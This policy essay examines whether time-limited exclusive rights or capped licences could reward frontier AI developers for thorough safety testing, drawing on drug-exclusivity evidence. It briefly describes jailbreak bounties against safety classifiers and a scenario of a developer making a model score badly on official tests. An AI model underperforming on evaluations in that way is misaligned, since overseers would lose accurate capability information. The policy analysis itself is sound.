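# Conditional exclusivity and licensing as incentives for frontier AI safety testing

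## Why developers may spend too little on safety testing

Conditional exclusivity lets a government reward a company for costly work without spending public funds. The government gives a company that meets a condition a time-limited right to keep rivals out of some activity, and withdraws the right if the company breaches the condition. For frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, the condition would be thorough safety testing. A developer that tested well would earn more because it faced less competition, but it would lose the right and the extra profit early if it cut corners. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sketched such a scheme in 2023, and no country appears to have adopted one.

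All of this assumes that developers, left alone, would test less than the public has reason to want. The argument for that assumption is fairly good, but there is little direct evidence for it.

### What the testing consists of

Safety testing checks whether a model can cause serious harm and whether its safeguards hold. Developers do most of it themselves, and outsiders do the rest.

Much of the effort goes into testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, do the work of AI researchers, or help a novice make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how the developer Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran "uplift trials", which measure how much a novice gains from access to the model. It also checked how far the model could automate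 the acquisition of a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Testers must try hard to draw out everything a model can do, because a dangerous model will look harmless if they don't.

In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker. Anthropic pays a bounty to anyone who finds a worrying "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The targets include classifiers, which filter the model's inputs and outputs, so the exercise also tests the safeguards. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The company says it met its goal of matching or beating all the bounty hunters combined.

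*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included scrutiny by people outside the developer in its proposed minimum standards for frontier models, along with risk assessments based on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has since begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access close to an employee's.

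Existing law leaves much of safety testing to developers' discretion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules*. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But each developer writes its own framework and largely decides how hard to push the model, how long to spend testing it and which outsiders can test it. Practice varies. Of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine cover when or how often to run evaluations and only seven cover drawing out a model's full capabilities. Amodei's essay calls for legislation on testing and auditing, which suggests that existing law is not enough.

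### Three reasons to stop early

Developers may spend too little on safety testing because much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who had no part in the decision, which economists call a negative externality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra round of testing costs $20 million and lowers by one in a thousand the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The testing is worth $100 million to society. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, the testing is worth $10 million to the developer, and a profit-maximising firm skips it. This can happen even when the developer is neither reckless nor mistaken about the risk. Anderljung and colleagues appeal to externalities in arguing for government oversight, and they judge self-regulation unlikely to suffice. Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume, in making their recommendations,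 that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.

A developer also loses part of the benefit of safety testing to its competitors, who can copy what it learns. The result of a test on one model may be of little use to the maker of another, but the test method, the list of successful attacks and the fix are easy to reuse on other models. Amodei sees this as an advantage, because other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where Anthropic could do so at similar or lower cost. This copying benefits the public, but it also gives each developer a reason to wait for another to pay for the original research.

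Finally, testing takes time, which competitors can use to catch up or pull ahead. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as its makers intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Some tests take far longer. In a post explaining changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. If a developer waited for the results before releasing a model, that model would be obsolete by the time they arrived.

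However, Amodei thinks that competition can also spread good practice through a "Race to the Top", because talented recruits, and sometimes customers, prefer careful companies. He says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. This is weak evidence, since he has a stake in the competition and offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. He also grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Nobody has measured how the two effects balance out for testing in particular.

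### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) helps show where in the industry the shortfall should appear. Its theoretical model has one supplier of a language model and several firms that build the language model into competing products. These firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

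The game has four steps. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm then adds any safety work it thinks worthwhile, and finally the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money through penalties or lost reputation, but cost the supplier nothing directly.

A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / N^β

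where N is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model, a is the cost that would remain after perfect safety training, b is the size of the penalty for falling short, and β governs how fast extra data helps. The supplier's data count for less than the firm's own, since they fit its business less well: N = k + n^ρ, with k the firm's data, n the supplier's, and ρ between 0 and 1.

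Competition pushes firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not, because the rivals lose them. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm gains (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much as the industry does from a cut in that firm's costs, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3.

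Adding firms can reduce total safety investment because it lowers each firm's profit. Whether firms spend too little also depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is industry profit plus consumers' gains, firms overspend only when competition is strong, which requires at least three firms at γ = 0.8 and at least eight at γ = 0.5. This benchmark excludes the harm that accidents do to consumers.

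The supplier's safety work benefits every firm, but the supplier is paid only through access fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. Under a flat subscription fee, if the firms still do some safety work themselves, the supplier invests a fraction φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the amount that would be best for the industry, where φ is its bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, the supplier captures half the benefit but invests only a quarter of that amount. Tsoy says only that the supplier "may" underinvest, because when it does all the safety work itself, fierce competition among its customers can push its spending back up.

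Frontier developers are the suppliers in Tsoy's model, so the result is of some use to anyone who wants to pay them for testing, but it has limits. The model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. This matters because the firms in the model pay for safety to protect their own sales, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. The main analysis also has only one supplier, so it doesn't include a race between suppliers. Finally, "investment" means gathering data for safety training. Red-teaming is one possible source of that data, so investment overlaps with testing before release but is not the same thing.

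### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-documented case of the race between suppliers is a change of policy at Anthropic. From September 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if capability tests showed that a model was close to a dangerous threshold and the company could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

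Anthropic's central reason was what it called a collective action problem, in which the overall level of risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer stops to add protections while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

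Besides competition, Anthropic wrote that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the protections the old policy implied might be impossible for one company to achieve. Williams and Freund report a further argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The same incentive gives a developer less reason to test thoroughly.

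Anthropic withdrew a promise about what it would do if safety tests came out badly. It kept its existing safeguards and took on a new duty to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so the episode is not an example of a company cutting its testing budget. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, think the collective action problem is real. They also point out that the old pledge had an escape clause for the case where competitors lacked similar protections, and say they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic itself attributes the change to pressure from rivals, which is a convenient explanation for the company. Later the same year, it delayed a training run without any rule requiring it to, which suggests that the pressure leaves some room for choice.

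Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In effect, the company says it would do more for safety if it had more time, and an exclusive right is a legal way to create that time.

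### An exclusive right and an ordinary licence

Policy writing on AI discusses licences far more often than exclusive rights, and the two are easy to confuse. A licence is official permission to train or release a model. Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing the release of frontier models, and potentially their development, as a way to enforce safety standards. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would have a similar effect. As Mathur describes them, they would require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties and let regulators block a release.

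A licence of this kind excludes only developers that fail the test. Many developers can hold one at the same time, so holders may earn no more than they would under ordinary competition. They gain some protection from rivals only if the government caps the number of licences or some applicants fail. Requiring a licence does help with the time lost to testing, because every developer under the rule has to stop for the same tests, but it doesn't reward testing beyond the minimum.

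An exclusive right protects its holder from competition, which lets it earn a rent, meaning profit above what ordinary competition would allow. The holder can lose that rent while remaining free to trade. A developer that loses its licence must stop the licensed activity, whereas one that loses only exclusivity can carry on, but its rivals may now do the same. Because the reward comes from restricting competition, it costs the treasury little but costs customers and competitors a good deal. Customers pay higher prices, and competitors lose business even though they may have tested just as carefully and come second. The size of these costs depends first on which activity the right reserves for its holder.

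## What the exclusive right could cover

Avin's scheme appears to be the only published proposal to give frontier AI developers a period of exclusivity. It describes in some detail the steps a developer would take but doesn't settle what rivals would be barred from doing.

### Avin's blueprint

In *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, Avin (2023) describes the scheme as a first draft and his own opinionated take, with most of its mechanisms drawn from others' earlier proposals. The scheme, *AI Regulation*, is a flow chart that follows one large model from the decision to train it until it leaves the developer's control.

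The scheme classifies planned models by risk before training, based on their expected capabilities. Low-risk models are exempt, and training a very-high-risk model is a serious crime. The developer of a high-risk model needs permission, which can be a licence from a national regulator or approval from a recognised peer-review process. The developer also writes a risk assessment, which an auditor reviews.

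The developer then trains a minimal version of the model and submits it to outside evaluators. It scales up in steps, sending the evaluators a saved copy of the model as it goes. If the model shows unexpected dangerous behaviour, the developer has to stop, report to the regulator, publish a warning and fund research into the behaviour. The same requirements apply when the developer later trains the model for particular jobs. Before release, experts try to make the model behave harmfully, and members of the public see demonstrations and give their view of its benefits and risks. Development stops if the risks outweigh the benefits.

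The exclusivity period starts at release and lasts "some years". During this time, the developer rolls the model out gradually, watches for misuse, fixes problems and shares good practice with the regulator and other engineers. When the period ends, an outside auditor reassesses the model, taking into account experience with it and changes in society. If the model looks safe enough, the developer or someone else releases it as open source. If it looks dangerous, a national body or an international consortium takes ownership and runs it.

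Avin models the period of exclusivity on drug patents, which expire after a set time so that generic copies can be sold, and he describes the idea as new to frontier AI regulation. He proposes that the competition authority and a central risk body agree on how long the period lasts. That pairing seems sensible because a competition authority has reason to want a short period, while a risk body may prefer a long one, since nobody can undo an open release.

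If the parallel with generics holds, rivals would be barred from using the developer's model during the exclusivity period, just as a generic manufacturer is barred from selling a patented molecule. But a developer that keeps its model's parameters secret already has that protection for as long as its security holds. On this reading, the scheme would leave developers with less, because exclusivity that could have lasted indefinitely would end in open release or public ownership. That may help reduce the concentration of power in developers' hands, one of the threats Avin lists, but it is a weak reward for testing. The blueprint also has no rule for ending exclusivity early when a developer cuts corners, although a regulator could add one.

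The length of exclusivity is also a problem. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, observes that newer models surpass frontier performance every year. Several years of exclusivity over one model would outlast most of its commercial value. To pay for testing, an exclusive right has to keep out competitors that secrecy doesn't, while the model is still worth buying.

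### Four possible rights

At least four kinds of right could do this, and they differ a great deal in whom they exclude.

| Right | Whom it excludes | From what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on similar models | Every other developer with a comparable model | Releasing that model during the term | A regulator that approves releases |
| Data exclusivity over a safety file | Developers that haven't done their own tests | Using the holder's test results to win approval | The same regulator, when it reads applications |
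| Limited number of licences | Every developer without a licence | Training or releasing frontier models | A licensing body, with help from data-centre owners |
| Patents with compulsory licensing | Nobody who pays the royalty | Using the patented safety method for free | The patent holder, through the courts |

Suppose developer A passes its safety tests in March, releases its model, and gets an exclusive right that lasts a year. Developer B has an equally capable model ready in April.

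A bar on similar models would hurt B most. B's model would stay off the market until the following March, however safe it was, and by then newer models would probably have overtaken it. If the right covered only models of similar capability, the law would encourage B to skip ahead to a stronger model, which would be exempt, rather than wait. If the right covered anything similar or better, A would have the frontier to itself for a year and little need to improve its model.

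Data exclusivity would let B release in April if B had done its own tests. A's protected file would be a safety case, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as "structured arguments supported by evidence" that justify the safety of a system. In medicine this protection is valuable because a generic is the same drug, so the original trials are good evidence about the copy. A's evidence would prove little about B's model, so B would gain little by relying on it. The right would matter mainly to companies that wanted to offer A's model, for example after an open release like the one in Avin's final stage.

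Lawmakers could extend the protected file to include A's test methods and its list of successful attacks. B would then have to devise its own and might end up with worse tests. Under Avin's blueprint, the developer instead shares good practice during the exclusivity period.

When the number of licences is limited, B's position depends on how many are left after A takes one. If the government issues three and A takes the first, B can take the second in April, so A gains no advantage over B. If A takes the last one, B has to wait until a holder loses its licence.

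What the exclusive right covers also depends on which activity needs the licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes three stages at which a government could require one: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A cap on training licences would stop B before it had spent money on a model it couldn't sell. It should also be easier to enforce, since *Certified Safe* describes large-scale training as detectable with straightforward measures. However, a developer needs a training licence before the finished model exists, so the licence could only reward A for how well it had tested earlier models. Smith doesn't propose a cap, and he warns that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful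 of powerful companies, which a cap would do deliberately.

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggests a much milder right. He wants to reward companies for safety research that competitors would otherwise copy for free. Under his proposal, a company could patent a safety method but would have to license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, at a modest royalty. B would release its model in April and owe A a royalty if it used A's method.

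Arbel's patents would reward inventing safety methods, not running tests. If A had spent an extra $20 million on testing with methods everyone already knew, it would earn nothing. A might also struggle to collect what B owed, because B would use the method inside its own company, where A couldn't see it.

A earns little for its testing from the two rights that leave B free to compete. A could earn much more from a bar on similar models or a tight cap on licences, but only if the government can keep B out.

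### The missing approval gate

A drug regulator can easily enforce exclusivity because every manufacturer already needs its approval. It only has to hold back applications for copies until the term ends. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on them. They think it would suit frontier AI badly without adaptation.

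The United States doesn't require AI models to be approved before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, asks agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not made it public by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

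The government has held models back anyway. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, objects that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

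These interventions show that the government can quickly take an American company's model off the market. But they are a poor basis for an exclusive right, because A has to know in advance what would earn the right, and B has to know what would infringe it. The June order also restricted who could use Anthropic's models but did not stop rivals from building their own.

Two bills in committee in Congress would give the federal government a say over powerful AI models before their release. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, the National Security Agency would review such models for 30 days before release and could extend the review by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require authorisation to develop them, according to Tom's Guide's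 *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Under either bill, officials would decide whether a model was dangerous. Barring similar models would require a separate and much more contentious law, because officials would also have to reject models they had found safe if another company's similar model had come first.

### What counts as a similar model

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, which a laboratory can check. But two general-purpose models can do the same work with entirely different parameters and training data, so a regulator would need some measure of capability to compare them.

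The computing power used in training is the easiest thing to measure. Avin mentions a tentative threshold of 10^26 operations from Anderljung and colleagues, but concedes that the metric is crude. ARI uses the same figure to help decide which developers its rules should cover, but calls it an imperfect proxy because more efficient methods may let models catch up with less computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that developers increasingly improve their models in other ways, such as having them reason for longer before answering. If B had reached A's level with less training compute, a rule based on that measure would not cover B's model.

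Benchmark scores are closer to what customers pay for. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into a capabilities index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly 8 points apart. A law that treated models within 8 points of each other as similar would count those two as the same product, while a much narrower band would exempt models that are nearly equal. The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. B would also have a reason to make its model score badly on the official test and then improve the model after release.

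Comparing models on one narrow capability ought to be easier, but companies would argue about that too. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic found that about six existing models could produce the same proof-of-concept code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, just as any company facing exclusion would have an interest in showing that its model was different.

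In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their argument isn't about exclusivity, but the approach would suit a limited number of licences, since the government would only have to decide which companies needed one. It wouldn't help with a bar on similar models, because the government would still have to compare one company's model with another's.

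Even a perfect measure of similarity would not solve the problem of independent discovery. A company might build a similar model with its own money and ideas, and finish a month after the first developer. Data exclusivity would not restrict this company as long as it ran its own tests, but a bar on similar models would. A patent, too, generally binds even someone who worked out the same method independently. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so such companies are common, and the bar would restrict them as much as imitators.

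### Open-weight, copied and foreign models

Even if the government keeps B off the market, A still has to compete with open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run and alter them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

If A's model was at the frontier in March, an open-weight model of the same standard would arrive around July. Without an exclusive right, A has the market to itself for one month, until B's release in April. A perfectly enforced bar on B would extend that to about four months. The right therefore gives A roughly three extra months without an equal competitor, even if its formal term is a year.

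The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. That would give A six extra months instead of three. The lag had also widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some customers will prefer a closed model even when an open one scores as well. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

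A government could forbid domestic companies to sell access to open-weight rivals, but it couldn't recall the copies that people had already downloaded. There is also little sign of a ban that broad in the United States. MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act, a bill before Congress, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Private customers could still use the models.

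Releasing a model also lets competitors learn from it. They can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate, but accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of abusing it. Anthropic says they ran more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

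If the accusation is right, Anthropic's terms of service forbade the copying but did not prevent it. An exclusive right would add a legal ban to the contractual one, but A would still have to detect the copying and enforce the ban against a company in another country. A could protect itself by giving fewer customers access to the model, but that would reduce the sales that were supposed to pay for the testing.

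Foreign developers can escape the right without copying anything. Arbel notes that jurisdictional and practical limits weaken the direct effect of American regulation on developers abroad, and exclusivity has the same weakness. If B is a foreign company, A's government can try to keep B's service out of the home market, but B can still release its model everywhere else in April. A then earns its extra profit only on domestic sales. The right works best against large companies in A's country that sell access to secret models, and these may well be the rivals that test most carefully.

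## How exclusivity has paid for testing in medicines and pesticides

For decades, governments have rewarded companies with exclusivity for testing medicines and pesticides. The results are the best available evidence on whether this incentive works, but they come from products that can't be sold without official approval, unlike most AI models.

### The compound and the data

Syed (2025), who teaches law at Berkeley, argues in *Does Pharma Need Patents?* that exclusivity suits test results better than it suits inventions. Syed divides what a drug company produces into two "information goods": knowledge of a compound, and knowledge from clinical trials of whether the compound is safe and effective in people.

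Clinical trials cost much more than finding a compound to test. The search takes many cheap attempts, and only about one candidate in a thousand reaches trials. Of the drugs that do, between one in ten and one in five win approval. Even on the industry's preferred estimates, trials make up around 70% of the cost of developing a drug.

A patent protects the compound, but it protects the trial results only indirectly, by keeping copies off the market while it lasts. Since 1984, American law has let makers of generic drugs rely on the original company's trials instead of repeating them. The regulator therefore makes the first company pay for expensive evidence and lets later ones use it almost for free. Syed thinks drug companies need protection because of this combination, not because of anything special about chemistry. In INET's *Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy*, a shorter version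 of the argument, he says generics cost 75–85% less than the brand on average. He would phase out drug patents and have the regulator protect trial data directly, with terms that reflect the cost, risk and value of the trials.

The usual reply is that a company normally has its patent before the big trials start, so it knows that nobody else will be able to sell the compound when the trials finish. Data exclusivity starts only at approval, and it doesn't stop a rival that runs its own trials. With data exclusivity alone, two companies might spend heavily on testing the same compound, and the fear of that could deter both. Drug companies consistently rate patents as more important than companies in other industries do.

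Syed concedes that patents now help to coordinate trials, and that some mechanism has to end the race before trials begin. But if he is right about why copying is so cheap, the companies' answers show that they need some kind of protection, which needn't be a patent.

His argument applies poorly to AI because it depends on two rules that don't exist for AI. No regulator requires the first developer to run a fixed programme of expensive trials, and none lets the second developer rely on the results. An exclusive right for AI would therefore have to bring about testing that the law doesn't already require, which one American scheme for medicines was designed to do.

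### Six months for testing a drug in children

Historically, only about a quarter of the drugs on the American market had enough data on children to support instructions on dosing, safety or effectiveness. Doctors prescribed the others to children anyway. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, encouraged companies to do more studies, but few did. In 1997 Congress offered companies paediatric exclusivity, which gave them six extra months of protection from generics in return for studies in children.

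The process starts with a written request from the FDA that specifies the disease, the number of studies, their size and design, and a deadline. According to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk, the company has 180 days to agree or explain why it won't. If it agrees, it runs the studies and sends in its reports. The FDA then has 180 days to accept or reject them, and checks only whether the studies answered the request and were done correctly. If it accepts them, the company gets six months on top of its existing patents and exclusivity. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the company gets no extension if the FDA decides less than nine months before the protection expires.

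Companies have considerable influence over the first step. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that the FDA had issued 394 written requests by the end of August 2010, 320 of them after a proposal from a company. KEI, an advocacy group that campaigns on the cost of medicines, objects that companies regularly lobby for requests. By the end of August 2010, the FDA had granted exclusivity for 173 drugs.

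The company earns the six months whatever the studies show, which is probably the best feature of the scheme. Twelve of the 59 drugs that companies submitted between 2002 and 2004 turned out not to work in children, which is useful for doctors to know. Studies done for exclusivity also supplied most of the evidence that certain antidepressants increase suicidal thinking in young patients, and an FDA committee voted for a prominent warning as a result. A company that agrees to test risks discovering something that damages its sales to adults as well. Companies would have had even less reason to look for such problems if the reward had depended on favorable results.

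A reward for AI testing could copy this rule, letting a developer keep its exclusive right even after reporting a dangerous capability. That would weaken, but not remove, the incentive to avoid admitting bad results that Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy. The drug companies were already selling their drugs to adults, so the extra six months had value even when the studies went badly. A developer that finds a serious danger before release may have to hold the model back, which would make exclusivity over it worthless.

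### What the six months were worth

Three studies have estimated what companies spent and gained. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) sampled nine of the 59 drugs from 2002–2004, one from each area of medicine. *Labeling changes and costs for clinical trials* (Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2018) covered all 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012, but could estimate returns for only 48. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) covered four cancer drugs.

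| Study | Drugs | Cost of trials per drug | Gain per drug | Spread of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 9 | Median $12.3 million | Median net return $134.3 million | Loss of $8.9 million to gain of $507.9 million |
| Sinha and colleagues | 54 (returns for 48) | Median $36.4 million | Median net return $176.0 million | Middle half between $47.0 million and $404.1 million |
| Sarpatwari and colleagues | 4 | Mean $39 million | Mean revenue $309 million | $42 million to $741 million |

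All three rows suggest that the reward usually exceeded the cost of testing by a wide margin, though they aren't strictly comparable. The last row gives revenue, from which the company still has to pay its other costs, and the studies use different methods and different years' dollars.

The figures from Li and colleagues need the most care. They worked out the value of the extra six months as

V = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × S / 1.08^t

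where S is the drug's annual sales and t is the number of years until its exclusivity ends. The first three numbers allow for discounts to buyers, variable costs and tax. The fourth turns a year into six months, and the denominator reflects an 8% annual return that the company could have earned elsewhere. The company therefore keeps about 16% of a year's sales, before any discounting for the wait.

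The median return in the table overstates what a typical company earned, because five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of the full 59. Median annual sales across all 59 were about $181 million, for which the formula gives a gain of about $29 million before discounting. The median after-tax cost of trials was about $10 million, which leaves a profit of roughly $18 million.

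Even that may be an overestimate, because the formula counts every sale the company makes during the six months as a gain from exclusivity, though some patients would have stayed with the brand after generics arrived. Sarpatwari and colleagues assume that generics take 55% of a brand's use in their first six months. On that assumption, the $29 million falls to about $16 million and the profit to about $5 million.

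Sinha and colleagues' larger sample makes this look somewhat pessimistic. For half the drugs, the net return was at least 6.8 times the cost of the trials, and for three-quarters it was at least 0.8 times. Most companies therefore profited from the scheme, though often much less than the makers of best-selling drugs.

Returns vary this widely because every company receives the same six months of protection. The value of that protection depends on the drug's sales, mostly to adults, and has little to do with the cost of testing it in children or the value of the results. In Li and colleagues' sample, a heartburn drug earned a net return of 74 times its trial costs, while an antibiotic lost money. Congress could have reduced the windfall by offering three months, which would have cut the median net return to $64.0 million. But the antibiotic would have lost more, and the researchers warn that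 companies might stop testing drugs like it. A fixed period of exclusivity for AI models would have the same flaw, since the developer with the most customers would earn the most from it, regardless of how much testing its model needed.

The scheme also does little to make companies hurry. The six months begin when the existing protection runs out, so a company gains the same extension whenever it finishes its studies, as long as it meets the cut-off. Companies earned exclusivity for the four cancer drugs roughly 11 to 13 years after the FDA first approved them. Children had no doubt been taking some of these drugs before then, but the drugs were at least still in use when the results arrived.

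Customers and insurers paid for all this through higher prices. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the cost to consumers exceeded the cost of the trials, and suggest that the government consider funding such studies directly.

### The same studies by order

The United States has also required companies to study certain drugs in children. The FDA first did so with a 1998 rule, which a court struck down in 2002. Congress restored the power in 2003 with the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA). Under the act, a company that wants to sell a drug with a new active ingredient, or an existing drug for a new use or in a new form, may have to study it in children. The company receives no extra exclusivity for complying. Drugs for rare diseases are largely exempt.

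Many companies have been slow to complete the pediatric studies that the FDA requires. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci et al., 2025) covers new drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2024, 222 required studies had reached their original due dates. Companies had completed 55.0% of them, and only 24.3% on time. More than half had received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. When studies failed to show that a drug was safe and effective in children, it took an average of 8.3 years to add that finding to the label, compared with 5.7 years to add a new pediatric approval.

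Some of the delay has innocent causes. Few children have any given disease, and parents may not want to enrol a child in a trial of a drug that a doctor can already prescribe. But the penalties were also weak. Until this year, the FDA could publish a letter naming the company, and in theory go to court to seize the drug or block its sale, but it couldn't seek fines. Karst (2026), in *The Dark Side of PREA*, explains that a law of February 2026 allows fines and even prison sentences where a company has not exercised due diligence. The FDA still can't withdraw a drug's approval for its maker's failure to study it in children.

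Karst, a lawyer who writes about the FDA, also gives the industry's side. He thinks the law can destroy a good drug, because the studies are expensive and companies must do them whether or not the drug makes money. He proposes that a company could avoid the duty by seeking approval for a generic copy of its own product, since generics are exempt, and then withdrawing the original. He knows of no case in which the FDA has approved such a copy.

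The evidence doesn't settle whether rewards work better than orders. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports that 768 products gained new paediatric labelling between 2002 and 2019, 63% of them under PREA, 21% under the exclusivity scheme and 16% under both. PREA's orders have changed more labels, but they also apply automatically to a large class of drugs, while a company can turn down a written request that doesn't look profitable. Completion rates don't help much with the comparison either, because companies volunteer for the reward and can choose the studies they expect to finish.

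The overlap between the laws matters for designing a new reward because, when one set of studies counts under both, the public pays high prices for six months in return for work the company already had to do. Under the U.S. Code's *Research into pediatric uses for drugs and biological products*, the FDA can also use the laws in sequence, by ordering studies of a drug already on the market after the company has declined a written request.

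One clear advantage of the reward is that it is easier to administer. To enforce PREA, the FDA has to establish that a company has failed in its duty and then act against it. Under the exclusivity scheme, the company has to prove that it did the work, and the FDA can refuse the extension if it didn't. An AI regulator with few staff might value that a great deal.

### Rare diseases and an old gout drug

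Paediatric exclusivity rewards companies for running extra tests on drugs they already sell. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 aims to get companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, which they might otherwise ignore because there are too few patients. For seven years after the first company wins approval, the FDA can't approve another company's version of the same drug for the same use. This is stronger than data exclusivity because it generally blocks even a rival that has run its own trials.

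Companies have argued about how much the right covers, even when their products contain the same active ingredient. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that approval of the drug amifampridine for adults with a rare disease blocked its approval for children with the same disease. As Wilson Sonsini's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* describes, Congress overrode the decision in February 2026 by limiting the right to the particular use the FDA has approved.

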